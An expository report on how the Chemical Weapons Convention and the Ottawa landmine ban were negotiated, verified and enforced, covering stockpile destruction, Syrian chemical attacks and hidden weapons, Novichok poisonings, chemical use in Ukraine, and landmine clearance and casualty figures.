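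By then the superpowers wanted to get rid of most of their gas. Masks and protective suits had made it less useful against a modern army, both countries had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and some of the old shells were leaking. In September 1989 they agreed to exchange data on their stocks. In a 1990 agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, they agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and start destroying them without waiting for a worldwide treaty. That agreement never entered into force, but it showed the other negotiators that the two largest owners were willing to give up their weapons. As with South Africa's nuclear bombs, the decision to disarm came before the treaty.

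### A ban defined by purpose

Negotiators could not simply ban a list of poisons, because some chemicals have both civilian and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, by the chemical industry's international association (ICCA), acknowledges that people could misuse some very common chemicals as weapons, either directly or after further processing.

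The Convention defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor counts as one unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic law enforcement. A waterworks may store tonnes of chlorine, but an army that puts the same chlorine into shells has made a chemical weapon. The definition also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

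Inspectors still need to know where to look, so the treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. *Fundamental Provisions*, published by India's authority for the treaty (NACWC), explains that negotiators chose the chemicals by their toxicity, history in warfare and commercial usefulness. The schedules determine only which plants a government must declare and which ones inspectors visit. They "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the treaty text published by the OPCW. The parties added the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, after an attack with one in England, but making them as weapons had been illegal from the start.

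| Group | Examples | A plant must be declared if it makes more than | Routine inspections apply above | Sale to non-parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 grams a year, or any amount for protective work | All declared plants | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol and other precursors with limited commercial use | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes | Banned since April 2000 |
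| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, triethanolamine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Only with a certificate of end use |
| Other organic chemicals | Much of the ordinary industry | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | No limit |

Schedule 1 chemicals have only a few peaceful uses. Doctors have treated cancer with a nitrogen mustard, and laboratories need small amounts of nerve agent to test masks and antidotes. A country may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined. It must make most of what it needs at a single small plant, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. For Schedule 2, the thresholds in the table also apply to plants that process or consume the chemicals.

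The limits on trade gave governments a reason to join. Three years after the treaty took effect, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that had not joined. Members can sell Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries only if the buyer's government certifies who will use them and for what, and that nobody will pass them on. This control is much weaker because it relies on the word of a state outside the treaty.

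### Routine inspections of industry

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that governments modelled it on the IAEA. Its inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and may stay for up to 96 hours. For a Schedule 3 plant, they give 120 hours' notice and may stay for up to 24 hours. They compare the plant's records with its declaration, follow the pipes from the raw materials to the waste, and may take samples. Above all, they check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical at the plant.

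Inspections of lower-risk plants are sparse. No plant may receive more than two routine inspections a year, and each country has a combined annual quota for Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants of three inspections plus 5 per cent of its declared sites in those groups, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can receive eight inspections a year, while one with 1,000 can receive only 20, so inspectors would need 50 years to visit each of its sites once. The OPCW selects sites partly at random, so owners cannot know when their sites will be inspected.

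From April 1997 to June 2014, the OPCW carried out more than 5,500 inspections in over 80 countries, according to the American Chemical Society. These included visits to more than 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 declared industrial sites. The society describes routine inspections as cooperative, with the team checking what a government has declared. Routine inspections make it risky to use a declared plant for weapons, but they would not cover a plant the government had kept secret.

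### The challenge inspection nobody has requested

The Convention deals with secret sites through challenge inspections. Any party may ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another party's territory, declared or not, and the other party has no right to refuse. It may receive as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member governments can block a frivolous or abusive request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote against the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request.

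The United States proposed inspections "anywhere, any time" in 1984, when few people expected Moscow to agree. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, and American officials then began to worry that inspections would expose their own military secrets. The convention's final text lets the inspected state shield sensitive equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. It also lets the state keep inspectors outside the requested area for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, which is long enough to move some kinds of evidence. In 1998 Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, an exception the convention does not contain.

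No party is known to have requested a challenge inspection. RFE/RL noted that none had ever been done when it discussed a possible inspection in Russia after the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty but did not ask for an inspection there. The OPCW's members have told its staff to stay ready for one, and the director-general was still reporting on that readiness in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022).

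Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. The accuser has to supply the information behind its suspicion, which may expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. If the inspectors arrive after a clean-up and find nothing, the accused country can claim they have cleared it. It may also demand an inspection in return, and the Council may consider charging the accuser for part of the cost if it decides the request was an abuse. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but 29 years without a request have probably made it less credible.

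### Why chemical companies helped to write the treaty

In the 1980s the negotiations in Geneva stalled over how to separate weapons chemicals from those in legitimate use and how to inspect private factories. Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, convened governments and industry in Canberra in September 1989 to break the impasse. Producers had previously disagreed about inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reports that representatives of 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers pledged to support a ban. An Indian defence institute's magazine on chemical and biological weapons describes the support of industry and civil society as critical to many countries' ratification (IDSA, 2012).

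The American industry was especially active. The Chemical Manufacturers Association represented 193 companies with more than 90 per cent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. In Senate testimony excerpted in FAS's *Industry, business support CWC*, the association's president, Fred Webber, said that it had at first shared many of the worries of the treaty's critics, especially about trade secrets. He said it had then helped write the rules for inspections and record-keeping, and had tested them repeatedly. As a result, negotiators learned what an inspector could check in a working factory, and companies got rules they could accept.

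The companies also needed to repair their reputation. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that private sales, often beyond the reach of government controls, had contributed to the spread of chemical weapons over the previous decade. American producers had already faced a scandal over Agent Orange, a toxic herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam. Supporting a ban on poison gas was a fairly cheap way to improve their image, because hardly any of their income came from weapons.

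Trade also mattered, because US companies would have faced the treaty's restrictions on sales to members if the United States had stayed out. Webber warned in a letter, quoted in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, that the industry could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales". The industry's exports were worth $60 billion, so the threatened loss was probably around 1 per cent. That was worth lobbying over, but it seems too small to explain why the industry supported the treaty for more than a decade.

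*U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) reports a speech in which a leader of the chemical industry's association complained that senators were still surprised in March 1997 to find the industry in favour of the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty the next month by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

### How a stockpile is destroyed

The procedure for stockpiles is much stricter than the one for factories. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a copy of the treaty's rules, details the procedure from the first list of weapons to the scrap metal left at the end.

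1. Within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, a state declares its weapons. It gives the coordinates of every depot, a plan showing each bunker, the total weight of each chemical, and the type, calibre and number of the munitions. It also reports transfers of more than a tonne a year since 1946, so inspectors can compare one country's account with another's.
2. The state secures the depots. From then on nothing may leave except for destruction. Staff may carry out maintenance, but they may not refill a shell or replace its casing.
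3. Inspectors count the weapons and compare them with the declaration. They choose which items to examine and have access to every part of the depot. They attach tags to some munitions for later sampling, and a tag shows if anyone has tried to remove it.
4. Until the depot is empty, inspectors return at 48 hours' notice and use seals and instruments to detect any removal.
5. The state tells the inspectors at least four hours before each shipment leaves for the destruction plant. Inspectors at the plant check what arrives, watch the destruction in person and with instruments, and monitor the analysis of samples.
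6. After each period of destruction, the OPCW confirms the amount destroyed. Once a depot is empty it confirms that too, and ends the inspections there.

The treaty defines destruction as an "essentially irreversible" conversion into a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons. A state may choose its own method, but it may not dump weapons at sea, bury them or burn them in open pits. Militaries had used all three methods. In the 1960s, for example, the US Navy loaded old ships with gas weapons and sank them.

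Most American plants incinerated their weapons. Remotely controlled machines behind blast walls opened each munition and drained it. One furnace burned the liquid at well over 1,000 °C and others treated the explosives and the metal, while filters and scrubbers cleaned the exhaust. The alternative is neutralisation, in which workers mix the agent with hot water or a chemical solution to break down its molecules. This leaves a large volume of toxic waste that needs further treatment. At Pueblo in Colorado, bacteria digested the waste from neutralised mustard gas. Russia relied mainly on neutralisation.

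### Deadlines, delays and cost

Eight countries declared stockpiles. The OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed at 72,304 tonnes, and Russia and the United States had held about 94 per cent of it.

| Country | Declared stock, tonnes (approximate) | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | July 2007 |
| South Korea (unnamed in OPCW documents) | Not made public | July 2008 |
| India | 1,000 | March 2009 |
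| Syria | 1,300 | January 2016 |
| Russia | 39,970 | September 2017 |
| Libya | 26 of mustard gas, plus precursors | January 2018 |
| Iraq | Remains in two damaged bunkers | March 2018 |
| United States | 27,770 | July 2023 |

The treaty set a timetable for destroying weapons filled with Schedule 1 chemicals. Owners had to destroy 1 per cent within three years of the treaty taking effect, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and everything within ten, by April 2007. The members could extend the final deadline to April 2012 at the latest. Russia and the United States both obtained the full extension but missed the new deadline. Russia finished on 27 September 2017, more than five years late, and the United States on 7 July 2023, more than eleven years late. The last American weapon was a rocket filled with sarin at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky, according to India's NACWC.

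In December 2011, knowing that the deadline would be missed, the members voted 101 to 1, with Iran against, to let destruction continue under closer reporting. They could have suspended a country's rights under the treaty, but inspectors were at the plants and could see that the weapons were being destroyed, and no penalty was imposed. The HDIAC, a US defence department information centre, points out that the United States finished before 30 September 2023, the date it had committed to after missing the treaty's deadline.

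The delays had practical causes. The engineers who designed the weapons had given little thought to taking them apart. Many held poison and explosive in the same casing, and the propellant in old rockets can become unstable. The Pueblo depot alone had about 780,000 shells and mortar rounds. Congress forbade the army to move chemical weapons between states, so the army had to build a plant at each of eight mainland depots, as well as one on a Pacific atoll. Each plant needed environmental permits. People near the depots feared the smoke from incinerators, and in the 1990s Congress made the army test other methods. The plants at Pueblo and Blue Grass, which used neutralisation, did not start until 2015 or later. Russia had little money for the work in the 1990s and opened its first plant in December 2002.

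The American programme cost about $42 billion, or roughly $1.5 million a tonne, against an early estimate of $1.4 billion. The chemicals themselves had been cheap to make. Russia spent less and had foreign help, including about $1 billion from the United States, most of it for a plant at Shchuchye in the Urals. Destruction on this scale required governments to keep paying for decades.

### What the inspectors could confirm

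Inspectors could verify that a declared stockpile had been destroyed because they had followed it from the depot to the furnace or chemical reactor. They counted the stockpile, made sure that nothing left unseen, identified the contents from samples and watched the plant until nothing remained. Shells are easier to account for than the material in a nuclear reprocessing plant because they can be counted individually. Unlike a computer file, each shell is also in only one place at a time. Agent in bulk containers had to be weighed, but inspectors could also check that each container was empty afterward.

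The finding covers only what governments declared. If a state had 10,000 shells and declared 9,000, inspectors would correctly confirm the destruction of 9,000. They can compare a declaration with production records and other countries' reports of transfers, but they cannot search a whole country. According to The News International, some states are believed to keep secret reserves. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs that Syria's former government had never declared.

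The treaty also has gaps. States do not have to declare weapons they buried on their own territory before 1977 and left there, or dumped at sea before 1985. Japan is still recovering and destroying munitions its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. Four countries had not joined by July 2023. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had never signed, and Israel had signed but not ratified.

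The parties also declared 97 factories that had produced chemical weapons, and destroyed them or converted them to peaceful use under inspection. The ordinary chemical industry remained, along with chemists who know how the weapons work and decades of published research. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* notes that a government that has lost its sarin and mustard gas can still turn to industrial chemicals such as chlorine, which German troops released at Ypres.

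## Chemical attacks and hidden weapons after the ban

Syria has been the hardest test of the Convention. Its government joined under threat of attack and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under inspection. But it hid other weapons, and its forces kept gassing people for years.

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held district outside Damascus. In a Security Council debate transcribed in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Britain put the death toll at more than 1,400 and Denmark at more than 1,000. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, which keeps lists of victims, counts 1,144. UN inspectors confirmed that sarin had been used but had no mandate to say who had fired it.

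The United States prepared to bomb Syria. Syria's ally Russia then proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the Convention on 14 September to avoid the airstrikes, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The worst chemical attack of the war happened before Syria joined.

Syria declared 26 sites linked to its programme and 27 production facilities, which were counted separately because one site can hold several. Trucks carried the chemicals through a civil war to the port of Latakia, and ships had removed the last of them by June 2014. American specialists neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals aboard a converted cargo ship in the Mediterranean, and plants in several countries destroyed the rest. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities.

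Inspectors soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), its monthly report for May, they have raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved seven. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of poison and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that inspectors could not check.

### How investigators identified the attackers

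Reports of chlorine attacks began in April 2014, while ships were still collecting the declared chemicals. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. It found definite or likely use in 20 cases, most involving chlorine.

In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in late 2017. In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to give the job to the OPCW itself, where no country has a veto. By February 2024 the joint team and its OPCW successor had blamed Syrian government forces for nine attacks and the armed group Islamic State for three.

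| Date | Place | Chemical | Who investigators blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2014 | Talmenes | Chlorine | Syrian forces |
| 16 March 2015 | Sarmin and Qmenas (two attacks) | Chlorine | Syrian forces |
| 21 August and 1 September 2015 | Marea (two attacks) | Mustard gas | Islamic State |
| September 2016 | Umm Hawsh | Mustard gas | Islamic State |
| 24 and 30 March 2017 | Ltamenah (two attacks) | Sarin | Syrian forces |
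| 25 March 2017 | Ltamenah | Chlorine | Syrian forces |
| 4 April 2017 | Khan Shaykhun | Sarin | Syrian forces |
| 4 February 2018 | Saraqib | Chlorine | Syrian forces |
| 7 April 2018 | Douma | Chlorine | Syrian forces |

At Khan Shaykhun, where sarin killed more than 80 people, investigators combined several kinds of evidence. The crater fitted a bomb dropped from the air, and Syrian warplanes had been near the town that morning. The sarin also contained the same distinctive impurities as ingredients that Syria had surrendered in 2014. The warplanes were the hardest evidence to attribute to rebels, who might conceivably have stolen chemicals or faked a crater but had no air force.

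The attack on Douma killed 43 people. The OPCW's team drew on 70 samples and 66 witness statements, and studied how two gas cylinders had damaged the buildings they hit. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. Fact-finding inquiries often use this standard of proof, which is lower than a criminal court's. Two former OPCW inspectors had disputed the agency's earlier report on Douma, and one of them thought it more likely that somebody had placed the cylinders by hand. The team considered and rejected the possibility that the attack was staged.

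Russia still does not accept these findings. In September 2026 it told the Security Council that armed groups had repeatedly held large parts of Syria, and that Islamic State had the skills to use chemical weapons. Investigators did blame Islamic State for three attacks, but they found that the weapons in the other nine had come from aircraft.

### Why chlorine is hard to ban

Six of the nine attacks attributed to Syrian forces involved chlorine, which is not on any of the Convention's three schedules. Factories use it to make plastics and medicines, and the world produces tens of millions of tonnes a year. The Convention therefore prohibits it only as a weapon.

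In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council ordered Syria to declare its remaining chemical weapons, including any "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". The double negative is clumsy but seems hard to avoid, because chlorine also has permitted uses, such as water treatment. An undeclared shell full of sarin is a violation wherever inspectors find it, but when they find a cylinder of chlorine, they have to work out what its owner meant to do with it.

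Destroying a stockpile does little to prevent chlorine attacks, because an army can buy more chlorine from ordinary suppliers. A chlorine attack is also harder to prove than a sarin attack, because the gas disperses quickly and many everyday materials contain chlorine compounds. Investigators therefore depend heavily on munitions, medical records and witnesses.

The Syrian government's heavy use of chlorine after 2013 is some evidence that giving up its declared stockpile reduced what its forces could do, because chlorine is much less deadly than sarin. But chlorine was also easier to deny and less likely to provoke American airstrikes, so commanders might have preferred it even if they had plenty of sarin.

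### What turned up after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Israel then bombed chemical weapons sites, among other targets, to keep the weapons from what its foreign minister called "radicals". In February 2025 the OPCW's director-general visited Damascus and called for a fresh start after "eleven years of obstruction", according to Global Issues' *Syria* (2025).

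Syria declared 26 sites, but the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme. The OPCW (2025) warned that many were in unsecured areas and that a third country had bombed some. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20. Samples from buried, decaying barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria had reported to the OPCW, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

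The inspectors had to leave Syria on 17 March 2026, after the war with Iran began. When they returned to the field in May, they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at sites near the northern coast and in central Syria. The bombs were the same type used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets resembled those fired at Ghouta, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. These matches make the earlier findings against Syrian forces more credible, though they do not prove who carried out the attacks. The undeclared weapons also show that Syria's declaration was false.

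Syria amended that declaration in June, adding a production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, some empty munitions and two storage sites. In July the Executive Council gave Syria back the rights that the members had suspended in April 2021. The 42 bombs that inspectors saw destroyed in August were also empty, but they were the first chemical munitions that the OPCW had verified as destroyed in Syria since 2014.

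The work was still going on in late November, when Syria's emergencies minister announced the destruction of a first chemical "missile", according to Shatta (2026) in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*. The minister may have been referring to one of the munitions destroyed in August. The next day the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said inspectors had found what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons. Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, dates that discovery to early November.

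Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, does not expect ever to have a completely accurate declaration. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that he blamed this partly on Israeli airstrikes. Even so, inspectors found dozens of hidden munitions within a year and a half of Assad's fall. They had suspected for years that Syria was hiding weapons, but they needed a cooperative government to find them, and Assad's had obstructed them for more than a decade.

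### Novichok and the new entries in Schedule 1

Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, as did a police officer who was also poisoned. That summer a local man found a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison and gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who died on 8 July.

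The OPCW's laboratories confirmed which chemical was used in the attack, but the agency did not say who was responsible. British prosecutors charged three men they identified as Russian military intelligence officers, and a public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Vladimir Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denies any involvement and says it never had a Novichok programme.

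None of the schedules listed Novichoks at the time. In November 2019 the Convention's members, including Russia, agreed by consensus to add four entries to Schedule 1, three covering Novichoks and one covering another class of nerve agents. This was the first change to the schedules since governments had agreed the treaty, and it took effect in June 2020. States now had to declare any facility making these chemicals and open it to inspection. This made it harder to pass off such work as ordinary research, but a government could still deny having any such facilities and declare nothing.

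In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent in his blood and urine that resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not on the list. Using it to poison someone was still illegal. Russia denied poisoning him.

### Tear gas and chloropicrin in Ukraine

The Convention lets police use riot-control agents such as tear gas but forbids armies to use them "as a method of warfare". One reason is that soldiers under attack cannot easily tell tear gas from something deadlier, and may retaliate with deadly chemical weapons. Tear gas can also drive soldiers out of a trench and into gunfire.

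At Ukraine's request, OPCW experts examined evidence from the front and issued three reports between November 2024 and June 2025. Each time, laboratories identified CS, a common tear gas. In the first case, they found it in a grenade and in soil from a trench in the Dnipropetrovsk region. The experts had no mandate to identify the attacker.

Ukraine's allies make more serious accusations. In May 2024 the United States said that Russia had also used chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent that some farmers now use to fumigate soil. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies said Russia's use of it had become common. The UK government also accused Russia of using chemical weapons and riot-control agents in its *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

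By then, Ukraine had counted about 9,000 chemical attacks since the full-scale invasion in 2022, and more than 2,500 people had reported symptoms. The Dutch government linked at least three deaths directly to the chemicals. Many of the attacks involved tear-gas grenades dropped by drones, so the total is not comparable with the number of attacks in Syria. Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemical weapons, and both deny it.

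The OPCW's three reports establish that a banned riot-control agent was present on the battlefield. They do not confirm the use of chloropicrin, an accusation that rests mainly on intelligence from governments that support Ukraine.

### Did the ban fail?

The strongest evidence that chemical attacks continued after the ban comes from Syria. In 2019 the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the war and blamed the government for 98 per cent of them. About nine-tenths came after the Ghouta attack, almost all of them after Syria had joined the treaty. The Syrian Network for Human Rights counted 222. Official investigators attributed nine attacks to the government, all of them serious breaches of the treaty. Their figure is firmer than either organisation's total, because both organisations relied heavily on witnesses and local monitors.

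The Convention's members did not suspend Syria's rights until April 2021, four years after the Khan Shaykhun attack, and Russia could block sanctions in the Security Council. The United States bombed Syria in 2017, and did so again with Britain and France in 2018, but the Convention did not authorise these strikes. Official investigators have attributed no chemical attack after the 2018 strikes to Syrian forces. The strikes may be part of the reason, though by then the government had recaptured many rebel areas and had less need of gas.

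The Syrian Network for Human Rights attributes 1,514 deaths to chemical weapons over the whole Syrian war. Subtracting its figure for Ghouta leaves 370 deaths in all the other attacks, in a war that killed several hundred thousand people. Iraq killed more people than that in its single attack on Halabja, and gas killed far more in the First World War.

Use by governments has also been rare. Between 1997 and early 2024, Syria's government was the only one that OPCW investigators blamed for chemical attacks, although they had no general power to name attackers in other countries. In 2025 the United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in 2024, which Sudan denied. That October the OPCW's director-general expressed great concern about a growing number of allegations worldwide (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025).

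The treaty does not fully explain this restraint, since most governments had little use for gas and might not have used it anyway. But destroying the declared stockpiles removed more than 72,000 tonnes of poison that a later government or rebel army might have used. Syria's 1,300 tonnes were gone before Islamic State seized much of the country's east.

Attackers have also faced some consequences. Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council in November 2023. In May 2026 Syria said it had detained 18 people suspected of working on Assad's chemical weapons programme, according to al-bab's *Syria arrests 18 chemical weapons suspects as Russia mocks renewed investigation efforts* (2026). By September it was preparing its first court hearing over the use of these weapons. Prosecutors may be able to use evidence that OPCW investigators gathered while Assad was in power, but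 Assad fled to Russia.

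## The landmine ban, continued use and the withdrawals of 2025

Antipersonnel mines were harder to ban than poison gas because soldiers in many countries were still laying them in the 1990s. Most armies had little use for gas by the time governments banned it.

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive device that goes off when somebody steps on it or catches a tripwire. By the mid-1990s more than 50 states had made them and about 130 held stocks, which campaigners estimated at over 250 million mines in total. Nobody had a good count of the mines already in the ground. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that in 1997 the Norwegian Nobel Committee thought there were probably more than 100 million. Later estimates were lower. The Red Cross estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month.

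The simplest mines cost about $3 each. They need no rare material or unusual machinery, so a country that can make hand grenades can make mines. There was no bottleneck for a treaty to control, as there is with enriched uranium.

Mines in the ground are also harder to get rid of than mines in storage. An army can count the mines in its depots and destroy them within a few years. Once mines have been laid, the army that owned them may lose control of the land or cease to exist. Records are often missing or wrong, floods can move the mines, and metal detectors have trouble finding those with plastic casings. Deminers have to search the ground strip by strip, and UN officials in the 1990s put the cost of removing one mine at $300 to $1,000. Like the ozone-depleting chemicals in old refrigerators, mines in the ground continue to do harm after production stops.

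### A treaty without the largest owners

Before the landmine ban, a 1980 convention on conventional weapons restricted how armies could use mines. In May 1996 its members tightened the rules, requiring mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find and mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to self-destruct. Its members negotiated by consensus, so the states that relied most on mines could block a ban.

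The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), which six charities and human rights groups founded in 1992, wanted a complete ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference in Ottawa for 50 states and 24 observers. At the end he unexpectedly invited them back in 14 months to sign a finished treaty. Austria wrote a draft, and Canada, Norway, South Africa and other small and middle powers took it through meetings outside the UN's usual disarmament forum. Campaigners helped shape the text and lobbied governments to support it.

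The final negotiation took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States arrived late and asked to keep using mines in Korea, to delay some duties for nine years, to exempt antipersonnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines, and to be able to withdraw in wartime. The other countries refused, and the United States did not sign. Russia and China have never joined either. Campaigners estimated at the time that the two held more than half of the world's stock.

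By not requiring consensus, the negotiators got a strict treaty, but the states with the most mines did not join. The ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won the Nobel Peace Prize a few weeks before 122 countries signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December 1997. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, after 40 ratifications, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

### The duties and the withdrawal clause

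The main terms of the Ottawa Convention are short.

- Article 1 forbids members ever to use, develop, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so.
- Article 3 lets them keep a small number for training people in mine detection and clearance.
- Article 4 gives each member four years to destroy its stockpile.
- Article 5 gives it ten years to clear the mined land it controls. It can ask the other members for extensions of up to ten years at a time.
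- Article 7 requires a yearly report on stocks, minefields and progress.
- Article 9 requires each member to enforce the ban on its own people, including through criminal penalties.

Members may not exempt themselves from any of this when they join. The treaty defines an antipersonnel mine as a device designed to be set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. This includes a home-made bomb with a pressure plate, but not a charge that a soldier sets off by remote control or a mine designed for vehicles.

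The treaty created no inspectorate, so governments mostly rely on each other's reports. Members can ask one another for explanations, and a majority can send a team of experts to investigate, but nobody routinely counts mines in depots as the OPCW counts gas shells. The ICBL's yearly survey, Landmine Monitor (2025), provides some independent checking by drawing on researchers in many countries, but the ICBL has no power to enter military bases.

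Most states have nevertheless complied with the stockpile rule. Only Greece and Ukraine are still in breach, having missed their deadlines in 2008 and 2010 respectively. Ukraine inherited about six million Soviet mines of a type that is dangerous to dismantle. Neither country has faced a formal penalty.

Under Article 20, a member that wants to withdraw must give six months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and explain its reasons to the other members and the UN Security Council. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, its withdrawal does not take effect until that conflict ends. The negotiators wanted to stop governments from dropping the ban when they would be most tempted to use mines. The rule also means that a government worried about an invasion has to leave while it is still at peace.

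### Mines destroyed and land cleared

By 2025, 94 members had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. The estimated world stock has fallen by much more, to perhaps 50 million, partly because information has improved. Campaigners once estimated that China had 110 million mines, for example, but in 2014 Chinese officials said they had fewer than five million.

About 40 states have stopped making antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor still listed 12 producers in 2025, but this included any country that had not promised to give up production. Only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing mines. The open trade had almost disappeared by the late 1990s. The treaty was only partly responsible, because many exporters had stopped before it, including the United States in 1992. More recently, Iran has advertised mines for export, and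 the United States announced two transfers to Ukraine in late 2024.

Clearance has been much slower than stockpile destruction. Global Rift counts 99 countries with mined land in 1999 and 57 in 2024. Thirty-two members have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026, three decades after its war. In 2014 the members set a goal of finishing everywhere by 2025. Only five had finished by the time of Landmine Monitor's 2025 survey, and 26 of the 32 that still had deadlines had been working for 20 years or more. A researcher for the survey told UN News (2025) that the target date now seems to be 2030.

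Members released 1,115 square kilometres of suspect land in 2024 and destroyed at least 105,640 antipersonnel mines. About 80 per cent of that land needed no digging because surveyors talked to residents, checked records and accident reports, and found no good evidence of mines. In 2025 teams physically cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 mines, according to *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) from the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), a British charity that does much of this work.

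International donors spent $571 million on clearance programmes in 2024, or about $5,400 for each mine that treaty members destroyed. This is a rough figure, because the money also paid for surveys and the removal of other explosives, and some of it went to countries outside the treaty. But even a tenth of $5,400 would be far more than the price of a mine.

The United States, one of the three largest donors, froze its funding for the whole sector in 2025. Ukraine alone could use far more money than donors now give. About 132,000 square kilometres of its territory may contain mines or unexploded ordnance, more than a hundred times the area that all the members released in 2024. Most of this land is probably safe, but farmers cannot assume so until surveyors have checked it.

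### Casualties since 1999

The ICBL's researchers have counted casualties every year since the treaty took effect. Their figures rose and fell with particular wars.

| Year | Recorded deaths and injuries |
|---|---|
| 1999 | About 9,200 |
| 2013 | About 3,500 |
| 2016 | More than 8,600 |
| 2020 | 7,073 |
| 2022 | 4,710 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

These counts miss many people, especially in war zones, and are not directly comparable with the Red Cross estimate of about 24,000 a year in the mid-1990s. They also include casualties from anti-vehicle mines and from bombs and shells that failed to explode, none of which the treaty bans. In 2024, factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of the 6,279 casualties, triple the number they caused in 2020 and the most since 2011.

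Landmine casualties in 2025 were the highest in five years. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), about 84 per cent of the victims were civilians, and half were children. Myanmar had the most casualties, with 1,891, and Syria had 1,602. Together they account for half of the world total, and neither country belongs to the treaty.

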